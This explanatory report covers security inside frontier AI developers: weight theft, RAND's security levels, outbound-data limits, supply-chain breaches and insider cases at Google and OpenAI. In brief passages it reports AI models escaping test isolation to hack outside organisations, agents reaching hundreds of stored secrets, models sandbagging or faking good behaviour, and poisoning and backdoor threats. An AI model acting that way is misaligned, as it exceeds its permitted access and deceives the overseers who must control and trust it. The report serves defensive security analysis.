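# Security inside AI developers and what government testing covers

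## What there is to protect inside an AI developer

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains its own large AI models. A frontier developer is one whose models are among the best of their time. Customers use the developer's released service, usually a chatbot or an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. They don't see the training data and code, the machines, the unreleased models, or the staff who know how these work together. They also don't see the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

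Product security protects the released service and its users, for example against misuse, malicious inputs and leaks of customer data. Internal security protects the developer's own weights, training systems, unreleased models, know-how and staff. A company can be good at one and poor at the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose public interface is well engineered, with rate limits and abuse monitoring, but whose training systems and stored weights are comparatively exposed.

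Security engineers judge the state of any asset by three properties: confidentiality, integrity, and availability. An asset is confidential if only people with permission can read it. It has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorization, and it is available if it is there and working when its owner needs it. Protecting one property sometimes weakens another. For example, a backup of a model's weights improves availability but also creates another copy that somebody could steal.

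### From raw data to release

The development pipeline is the chain from data collection through training, testing and internal use to release, together with the code, machines and people it needs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out the stages in order in the *International AI Safety Report*, but note that in practice they overlap and repeat.

The first asset to protect is training data. Developers gather text, images and audio from across the internet, filter them, and pay people to label or write more. Much of the raw material is public, but developers keep their selection of examples and their instructions to labellers secret. In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach, but not the hackers' claim to hold up to four terabytes of its data, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s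 breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* reported that the AI developers worried less about the personal data than about their labelling protocols, selection criteria and training strategies. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* gives the same reading. Clubic also counts Google among the clients, so the break-in may have exposed the methods of four competitors. It is unknown whether any rival obtained a usable method.

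An attacker can also plant harmful examples in the training data, which is known as poisoning. Filters are the usual defence. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present), describes how an attacker could corrupt the examples used to train the filter, so that it lets poisoned data through. The paper suggests splitting the filtering work among teams so that no single insider understands all of it, but acknowledges that this concentrates power in the few researchers who know the filtering pipeline. It also calls the protection of algorithmic secrets in general "significantly underdeveloped".

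The next assets are training code and algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that make training work. Developers hold these insights in code and documents, and also in people's heads, where access controls can't protect them. A thief who takes the insights still has to find the machines and data himself, but he gets help building the next model, whereas stolen weights give him only one model. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have lost this kind of research to theft, and they think there are likely more cases that the public doesn't know about.

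The code runs on a computing cluster. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers rent those chips from another company. An intruder could use the machines for their own purposes, stop the training run, or read weights, code and data while the chips process them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field needs most. Hardware that protects weights, code and data during computation ranked fourth in importance.

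A developer has many sets of weights to protect. Brundage and colleagues list them: several checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training), variants from later training, internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions for particular customers, and sometimes weights in a data centre that a customer controls. Some of these copies would be more dangerous than the finished product if stolen, because the developer has not yet trained them to refuse harmful requests.

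After this first stage, developers train the model further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a human or automatic grader rewards good attempts. Whoever controls the grader influences what the model learns. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists the points where a saboteur could interfere, including the practice tasks, the AI-based graders and the training code. It also reports that Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning at least twice, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable for anyone monitoring it. A company that makes this mistake by accident would presumably have some trouble noticing a careful outsider who did the same thing on purpose.

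Then the developer tests the model in a test environment, a computer system meant to be isolated from everything else. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, so an attacker who wants a flawed model to pass would benefit from false results. Models can also falsify results by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming to hide what they can do. The isolation can also fail. Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that a testing contractor's configuration error in 2026 gave a Meta model access to the internet.

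Before release, and often during testing, the developer's own staff and systems start using the model for code review, security monitoring or research. This is called internal deployment. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public release. Delaney and colleagues give three weeks for GPT-5, but that is only how long METR, an outside testing organisation, had access before release, and the real period may have been longer. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April.

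Delaney and colleagues think this stage deserves more concern than it gets. An internal model may have access to the training systems, the safety tests and the weights, and it is usually more capable than anything the company sells. Staff may also run a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the usual safety filters. Almost nobody outside the company examines how these models are used. Delaney and colleagues worry about sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse by an insider, and theft of the weights. They expect the gap between internal and public models to widen if developers start withholding models that speed up AI research, so as not to help their competitors.

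In the last step, release, the developer combines the model with filters, a user interface and other software, and copies the weights onto the machines that serve customers. Outsiders can then keep probing the model for ways around its safeguards. Some developers also publish the weights, making the model "open-weight". Those weights are no longer confidential, but the developers typically keep the training code and data private.

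### Where the threats come from

Outside attackers range from amateurs to state intelligence services. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Thefts could still have happened, since a thief has no reason to disclose one and the victim has several reasons not to. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Defences at that level may stop criminals but not a capable state.

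Insiders are people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors, who misuse it or act under someone else's pressure. They do not need to break in, so many defenses against outsiders do not stop them.

Suppliers are the companies and volunteer projects whose goods and services the developer relies on. The attack on Mercor shows how long the chain of suppliers can get. By Clubic's account, the hackers first compromised Trivy, a free security scanner, and used it to steal the publishing credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI services. With those credentials they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The versions were available for only forty minutes, but that was long enough for the hackers to get into Mercor, which held the AI developers' material. The attack didn't require any mistake by those developers beyond their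 choice of supplier. The same hackers also attacked availability, by spreading a program that wipes servers set to Iran's time zone. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM was compromised again in October 2026, with about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package.

The models are the newest source of threat. A model that can write software and operate a computer can also attack the computer it runs on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (usually meaning passwords and keys), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The experts Gekker and colleagues surveyed had already put the study of attacks by AI models on their host systems fifth on their list of cost-effective work.

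Delaney and colleagues apply the same test from detective work to rogue employees and rogue models, asking whether the person or model has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. The argument that a model lacks the means gets weaker as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on access controls and monitoring, which have to be attacked repeatedly to find out whether they work. The authors therefore expect the case for a model's safety to depend more on motive in the long run, but motive is the hardest of the three to measure, and models sometimes fake good behaviour.

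### Product security and internal security compared

| | Product security | Internal security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset | The released service, its users and their data | Weights, training code and data, unreleased models, know-how, staff |
| Attacker | Customers who misuse the service; outsiders who feed it malicious inputs | Criminal and state hackers, insiders, compromised suppliers, the developer's own models |
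| Typical failure | A user gets the model to answer a request it should refuse | Someone copies the weights, or alters training data or code |
| Who suffers | Users, and the targets of misuse | The developer first; then anyone a stolen or altered model harms |
| Who can see the failure | Users, outside researchers, the developer | Often only the developer, and sometimes nobody |
| Can a patch undo it? | Usually, from then on: the developer changes a filter or closes an account. Leaked customer data stay leaked | Theft: no. Tampering: perhaps, if someone finds it and a clean copy exists |

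The last row matters most. When a password or an access key leaks, its owner can cancel it, which makes it useless to the thief. The October attack on LiteLLM happened because the project skipped this step. Martin reports that the project noticed an exposed key in May and took down the file that contained it, but never revoked the key. Weights can't be cancelled, because they are numbers that work on any suitable hardware without a connection to the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers publish weights on purpose, hosting sites can later take the files down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it or host it elsewhere.

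Most of a model's safeguards also fail once someone steals its weights. Some run on the developer's machines, such as input and output filters, abuse monitoring and account bans, so the stolen copy doesn't include them. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. A thief can undo this by training the model further on harmful examples, which researchers have shown to work on open-weight models. Removing dangerous material from the data before training gives protection that remains in a stolen copy, because the model never learned the material. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which such filtering withstood harmful retraining ten times better than defences applied later, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

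The closed models' short lead over open-weight ones limits the damage a theft can do. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. On that estimate, a thief gains months over someone who waits for a free download. If the model's main danger is that it finds and exploits unknown software flaws, those months could still be enough time to do serious damage.

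There are good reasons to doubt that product security and internal security are separate. The released service runs on weights that the same company stores, and the same staff accounts may open both. Delaney and colleagues argue in a footnote that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing a released one, and possibly harder. They give no evidence, but the claim is plausible because a model with millions of users has to run on many machines in many places, while an internal one does not. If they are right, weight theft is not a special problem of unreleased models.

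The argument covers only outsiders who try to steal the weights directly, and the paper uses it to explain why it sets them aside and focuses on insiders and models. It also addresses only how hard the theft is, and the same paper predicts that internal models will become more attractive targets as they pull ahead of public ones. Brundage and colleagues list internal code repositories and experiment-tracking systems among the places a company may leave exposed, and pieces of an unfinished model would probably be there.

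Distillation also blurs the line between internal and product security. A rival buys ordinary access to a released model, collects its answers and trains its own model on them, which copies some of the original's abilities without a break-in. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that two senior US officials nonetheless called the practice "stealing" in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model. The newsletter adds that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from copying and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. The loss is internal, because know-how leaks to a competitor, but the defences, such as rate limits and checks on suspicious accounts, belong to product security.

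So security inside the company and safeguards on its product overlap in the people and machines involved, and in the methods of attack. They are still worth distinguishing because a failure of one affects the other more than the reverse. A user who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer has not obtained the weights, but someone who steals the weights can avoid every filter on the public service, however well those filters work. A company could pass every test of its product and still have its weights stolen.

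### Model evaluation and security audit

The usual way to check an AI developer from outside is a model evaluation: a test that gives a model tasks and measures what it does. A tester might ask it to break into a practice computer, or to help with a dangerous experiment, and score the attempt. A security audit examines an organisation's controls, records and systems. The auditor wants to know who can copy the weights, whether the logs would show it, and what happened the last time something went wrong. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the company behind it. The narrower sense is the useful one here.)

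Testing a model cannot reveal that it has been stolen, because a copied model behaves exactly as it did before. Testing might reveal tampering, but only if the tester happens on an input that brings out the change. Test scores can also miss flaws in the testing setup. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests as far back as April 2026, and that the company found out in July, when it audited its own testing.

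Most outside scrutiny is nevertheless evaluation. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field in December 2025, found that third parties looked mainly at what models can do and tend to do, and seldom at how companies manage risk. Most of these testers had the same access as an ordinary user. The paper proposes four levels of audit. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months with one system, can switch its safety filters on and off, and otherwise relies largely on the company's written statements. The next level takes at least months and adds samples of training logs, records of the company's computing use, accounts of past incidents, and interviews with staff from several departments. Auditors at these two levels can catch mistakes but would probably miss a deliberate lie. The upper two levels are meant to catch lies as well, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody can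 carry them out yet.

Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among their priorities, and disclose that several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits. Irregular is also the contractor whose configuration error put Meta's model on the internet. A developer that gives an auditor deep access to its systems has to protect itself against the auditor's mistakes, as it does with its other suppliers.

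## RAND's security levels for model weights

In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how an attacker might steal a frontier model's weights and what a developer would have to do to stop it. People who work on AI security now use its five security levels as a common scale, and some laws and company commitments also include them.

RAND (2024) considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not tampering or the theft of data or source code. A later RAND report extends the method to algorithmic insights. The 2024 report chose weights partly because they are the product of everything expensive in training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Weights are also easier to guard than know-how, because a frontier model's weights take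 up terabytes and few of its users need to read them.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 employees of frontier AI companies. With their help it listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to the weights. A vector made the list if RAND found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret. The vectors fall into nine categories:

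- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing passwords and keys
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or planting a job candidate

The attacks RAND lists range from cheap ones, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, to a military takeover.

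RAND then defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It estimated how likely one operation by each class was to succeed through each vector, giving 190 estimates. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, follow from these estimates. Each is the defence that should stop the attacker class with the same number.

### One flaw and five attackers

One of the 38 attack vectors is finding an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the software and hardware that train and run models. Developers build this stack quickly and with a lot of outside code, so it tends to have more flaws than older kinds of software. In December 2023, researchers disclosed a flaw in Transformers, a popular library for running models, that let attackers run their own code. RAND estimated each class of attacker's chance of success as follows.

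| Attacker class | What one operation can draw on | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Up to 20% |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 20–40% |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money but real access | 60–80% |
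| OC4: standard state operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, and state resources such as legal cover | 60–80% |
| OC5: top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of the public's | Over 80% |

For this vector, RAND's estimate rises most between the lone professional and the crime syndicate. A state operation with ten times the syndicate's budget stays in the same band, so defending against serious criminals takes almost as much work as defending against an ordinary intelligence operation. But states are much more capable than criminals of planting a job candidate. RAND gave a crime syndicate at most a 20% chance of doing so, a standard state operation 40–60%, and a top-priority one over 80%.

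It is easy to read too much into these percentages. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 defences, so "over 80%" is not the chance that a state could rob OpenAI. Success means a step that directly helps the attacker towards the weights, and he may need several more steps to get them. The estimates are also for one attempt by one attacker. If ten amateurs each had a 10% chance, and their attempts were independent, at least one of them would succeed about 65% of the time. (Real attempts aren't independent, since a repair that stops one amateur usually stops the rest.)

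RAND's scores are expert opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of their views rather than an average. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about spies, physical break-ins and states. RAND marked the machine-learning vector as one that could change very rapidly. AI models have become much better at finding software flaws since 2024, so the amateur's chance of success is probably higher now.

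### From attackers to levels

RAND scored each attacker's chance of succeeding with each attack vector from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance of up to 20%. It placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on the vector that the defence addresses. The machine-learning flaw scores 2 for the professional opportunist, so defences against it begin at SL2. RAND then adjusted the lists in several rounds with its experts. The placement rule means a level can leave open a route that works almost one time in five. Some vectors, including armed break-ins, score 1 for every attacker below a state and higher for states. RAND gives their number as eight in the text, but its table shows nine.

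| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | OC1 | Encrypted weights, access logs, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | OC3 | A few central copies, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
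| SL4 | OC4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network except for public service, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND asks for more independent layers of security at the upper levels because a state may know of many flaws that nobody else has discovered, and can use several at once. A layer is independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed.

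The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but argued over details of SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

### Copies, people and interfaces

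RAND (2024) recommended several measures for developers to take first. It said that none was widely used at the time, but that all were feasible within a year.

The simplest way to protect weights is to keep fewer copies, because a thief needs only one and will look for the one with the weakest protection. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and a laptop stolen from the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal records of 17.5 million people. An AI developer's checkpoints and research versions carry the same risk. Under SL2, RAND lets researchers copy weights to other servers, even if nobody tracks the copies, as long as every copy has the same protection. Under SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some developers might also leave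 a fake copy on a poorly protected server to detect intruders, since nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. Many of RAND's experts thought such traps useless.

When fewer people have access, fewer insiders can steal the weights and outsiders have fewer accounts to hijack. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work on them directly in an isolated room, and 20 may make copies. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code. Some experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the total number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

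A hardened interface lets people use the weights without reading them. A chatbot's interface only needs to take in text and return text. Researchers who train the model further need more, and RAND proposes two narrow functions for them. One passes data forward through the model and returns the final result. The other passes corrections backward through it, which is how a model learns. The security team has to inspect every such function for ways to abuse it. For example, if a function returns a single weight, a thief can call it a trillion times to collect a trillion weights. Text-only interfaces also reveal a little about the weights. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to work out the table that links words to internal numbers in several OpenAI models.

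If researchers need more freedom than this, RAND offers two other arrangements. They can run any code they like on a machine that can send data out only very slowly, or they can work in a sealed room with no network and no devices.

### The arithmetic of outbound data

Limiting how fast data can leave is the one defence whose strength anyone can calculate. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second can steal all of it in just over five and a half hours. If the connection carries only 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft takes about five and a half years, by which time the model is probably obsolete.

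The limit applies even if nobody notices the theft. If it is a physical property of the cable or network hardware, an intruder who controls every computer inside still can't raise it. For SL4, RAND proposes a hardware limit on the combined output of all connections, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the model above, that is 100 gigabytes a year, less than a third of what a limit of 1 gigabyte a day allows.

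The calculation changes if the thief doesn't need all 2 terabytes. A model still works decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, a quarter of its original size. Many large models also use only some of their parts, called experts, for any given word. RAND warns that even 25% of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 MB a second | At 1 GB a day | At 100 GB a year |
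| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights, two bytes each | 2 TB | 5.6 hours | 2,000 days | 20 years |
| All weights, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.4 hours | 500 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 GB | 21 minutes | 125 days | 15 months |

So 1 gigabyte a day is not a safe limit for this model if the thief is patient and compresses the weights well. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their real size, and to base the limit on that smaller size.

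Quotas for individual researchers need the same care. RAND gives the example of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to take the 4-bit version of this model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months.

The limit on outgoing data does not prevent physical theft, since two terabytes fit on a drive smaller than a phone. The upper levels therefore also require staff to fill USB ports with glue and guards to inspect devices, and they forbid anyone to enter alone. Encryption helps because a stolen drive is useless without its key. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long, so sending it at 1 gigabyte a day would take about three thousandths of a second. RAND notes that attacks which measure a computer's electricity use or radio emissions are probably too slow to steal weights but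 can steal a key.

The limit also depends on the model being much larger than the answers that have to leave. This is true for a research team but less so for a public service, where every answer counts as outgoing data. A hundred gigabytes of plain text is roughly 17 billion words, enough for about 230,000 answers a day of 200 words each for a year. A popular chatbot would need many separate installations, each with its own copy of the model and its own allowance, and a thief inside several of them could take a different piece of the model from each. RAND's experts, who may have had different users in mind, had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool with little burden on honest users, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

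The assumption would also fail for small models. The 4-bit version of a model with 10 billion parameters is 5 gigabytes, so if such a model became dangerous enough to guard, a thief sending out 1 gigabyte a day could steal it within a week.

### Confidential computing and red teams

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, and anyone who controls the computer may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by having the chip work in an isolated area that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read. The chip creates the key for the weights inside that area and never releases it. It can also prove to a remote computer what hardware it is and what code it is running, so that computer can refuse to send anything to an altered machine.

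RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and gave no protection against an attacker with physical access. These gaps remained two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and that manufacturers still exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. An attacker can also extract data by combining several operations that the chip accepts, even though each may be harmless on its own, and current products cannot prevent this.

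A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. At SL2, RAND asks for an outside review with a penetration test. At SL3, the red team must be among the best available and have enough money for complicated attacks. It also gets the design documents, the source code and an employee's login, because a real attacker may have studied the system for longer than its builders or be one of them. The team tests each layer of defence separately, and a failure in any layer counts as a failure of the whole system, even if the other layers would have stopped the attack.

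At SL4 the developer also repeatedly tries to smuggle out its own weights, by hand and with automated tools. One expert told RAND that such tests found unintended communication about 300 times a year on classified government networks with no internet connection. Red-teaming is the only one of these measures that tests whether the others work as planned.

### From benchmark to standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that its levels were a rough guide, not a standard. Two documents from 2026 go further by adapting NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what it has to add.

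RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, lists 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that criminals or insiders could feasibly use. (The 2024 table gives 29 vectors a score above 1 for that class of attacker, so RAND has presumably revised its list.) RAND expects that a developer could introduce the controls step by step in 6 to 12 months. In 2024 it had already described its priority measures as feasible within a year. More than two years later, its researchers still saw a need to write out in detail how to reach SL3, the middle of the scale.

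The SL5 standard comes from a non-profit task force founded in March 2025, with about a hundred security engineers and other specialists from AI companies, data centres and government. After an update in June 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls in 10 families, compared with 262 controls for SL3. The number is lower only because the draft leaves out everything a developer could do at short notice, which later versions will add.

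Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Much of the work has to start years earlier, beginning with the buildings. The draft borrows from the rules for rooms in which US intelligence staff handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier, and windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and filters on the power supply stop anyone from learning what the machines are doing by measuring their electricity use. Builders have to design most of this in from the start, because adding it to a data centre full of running machines would be slow and expensive.

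Chips have an even longer lead time. The draft calls for AI chips that guard their own memory, encrypt their traffic with other chips and detect physical tampering. These features take years to develop, and a manufacturer decides on them early in the design. A developer that waits until it needs them may not get them until the next generation of chips.

Finding and vetting staff also takes time. The draft has five grades of clearance, and only people with the highest may enter the protected area unescorted, always at least two at a time. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company can't investigate people the way a government can, and they don't know whether private vetting will ever be good enough against a major intelligence service.

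Inside the buildings, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks within a larger network that has no outside connection. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single site, and any transfer above the outbound limit must go on an encrypted disk. The draft also protects more than RAND's original study did, including research, software, and the data that goes into a model. Data is the least settled part of the draft. Everything from outside has to wait in a separate area while filters and people check it for hidden attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing filter can stop a sophisticated attacker.

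### Where developers stand

There is no reliable public estimate of the level any developer has reached. The most specific claim, mentioned above, is that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. The public knows of this claim only through press reports, without the evidence behind it, and "at or below SL3" covers three of the five levels.

RAND's own remarks are vaguer and mostly concern the lower levels. In 2024 many of its experts believed companies already had many of the measures in place, especially at those levels. In its later work on algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that the lower levels match good practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". RAND was more definite about the top level, SL5, which it called impossible in 2024. The task force does not expect it before 2028.

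The evidence is weak partly because RAND defined the levels by which attackers a system would probably stop, and nobody can observe that directly. At SL3, for example, a system would probably stop a crime syndicate or an insider. A company with no known theft may be secure, lucky, or unaware of a theft. Most state-level intrusions last for years before anyone finds them, and several of RAND's national security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority. An assessor with access to the company's systems can check whether it has the measures RAND lists for a level. Even then, a single rating for the whole company may mislead, because a developer can guard its main copy at SL3 and leave an old checkpoint at SL1. Testing the model would not help, because its behavior doesn't depend on how well the company guards its weights.

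The people who could give a better estimate mostly work for the companies. Developers' staff made up nearly half of RAND's interviewees, and Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic for their contributions. These people know the systems best, and a standard written without them would probably be worse, but they are not independent judges of how their own employers would score. Incidents provide some outside evidence. In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached hundreds of stored secrets in the company's own systems, which suggests that internal access was looser than SL3 would allow but is weak evidence about the weights in particular.

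### The cost to research

One objection to the higher levels is that they slow down research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside fails SL3 because it gives its user full access to the weights. The SL5 draft also forbids interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher can't try something, look at the result and change a line. Training one model across several sites may become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues suggest synchronising the sites once a day by carrying disks between them, but call the idea speculative.

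RAND's reply is that most people don't need the weights, only what the model does with them. This seems right for people who only read the model's results. A quota of 1 gigabyte a month is about 170 million words of text, which would take one person about 15 years to read at two hours every evening. The reply is much less convincing for researchers who study the model's internal signals. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording everything takes 2 megabytes per token and uses up the month's quota after 500 tokens, less than a page of text. These researchers would have to do their analysis next to the weights and take out only the conclusions. Many of them work on making models less dangerous, so the quota would also hinder safety research.

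The task force would instead keep most experiments outside the enclaves, on the larger isolated network, where people and models could run new code without a full review. It asks developers only to prepare for SL5 now and to accept the restrictions later if a model calls for them. That eases the burden in the first few years, but the draft's main use case is a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Theft would be most damaging at that point, but a delay would also hurt the company most, because rivals may be only months behind, so it could easily put off the switch.

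No one knows how large the delay would be, and the opinions RAND collected about it varied widely. A developer could learn a good deal by having one research team work under an output limit for a few months and measuring how much less it gets done.

### Whether the weights are worth it

A more basic doubt is whether model weights are worth protecting in a windowless bunker if a competitor can wait less than a year for an open-weight model of similar strength or copy many of the same abilities through distillation.

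The case for guarding against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) has become stronger since RAND's 2024 study. RAND gave a crime syndicate or a standard state operation a 20–40% chance of succeeding at it, and a top-priority state operation 40–60%. If US officials are right about how the Chinese model Kimi K3 was made, a commercial rival has already distilled a frontier model, and those estimates look low. A developer that reached SL4 for its weights but did nothing about mass copying through its public service would still be exposed to distillation.

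RAND's study covers only models whose weights are critical to secure, and RAND sees no point in guarding copies of a model that the developer has already published. A developer also keeps its later models in the same enclave as the first, so the defences protect a lead of some months with each new model.

Copying a model's outputs also gives a rival less than stealing its weights. The rival gets only the answers the service allows, and has to ask so many questions that the developer may notice and cut off access. Someone with the weights has no such limits and can retrain the model to drop its refusals. That difference matters a great deal to an intelligence service that wants help with cyberattacks or weapons, but it may not matter much to a company that wants a good, cheap chatbot.

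The best answer to this objection is that outsiders can't train on the outputs of an unreleased model, and an open-weight equivalent may not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research the models do inside the company, and less from serving customers. If so, the weights most worth stealing will belong to models that nobody outside the company has used. The objection is a fairly good argument against SL5 for a chatbot already on sale, but a poor one when the model is internal and well ahead of anything public. It has little force against SL3 in either case, since SL3 measures also keep out ordinary criminals and RAND thinks they take a year at most to put in place.

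## Employees with access at OpenAI and Google

In two federal cases in San Francisco, prosecutors have accused engineers of taking secrets from frontier developers. Neither case involves model weights. Linwei Ding copied files about Google's computing clusters, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan recorded meetings at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial should begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

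### Ding's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists what prosecutors said he took: designs for Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips and a custom network card, along with the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. This material would help a thief build a supercomputer to train an AI model, but it doesn't include a model he could run.

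According to court records cited in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Ding copied Google's files into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors dated the first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last to 2 May 2023. They first counted more than 500 files, raised that to more than 1,000 in a revised indictment, and showed the jury over 2,000 pages. Sending the files from Google's network to a Google service may have helped Ding avoid notice, because it probably looks more ordinary than an upload to an outside server.

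Soon after the uploads began, a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan cited his experience with Google's platform and promised investors that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company, and prosecutors said a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China.

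In December 2023, about a year and a half after Ding's first upload, Google was alerted to files he was moving. He told an internal investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google then learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference, and the FBI obtained warrants to search his house and his cloud account.

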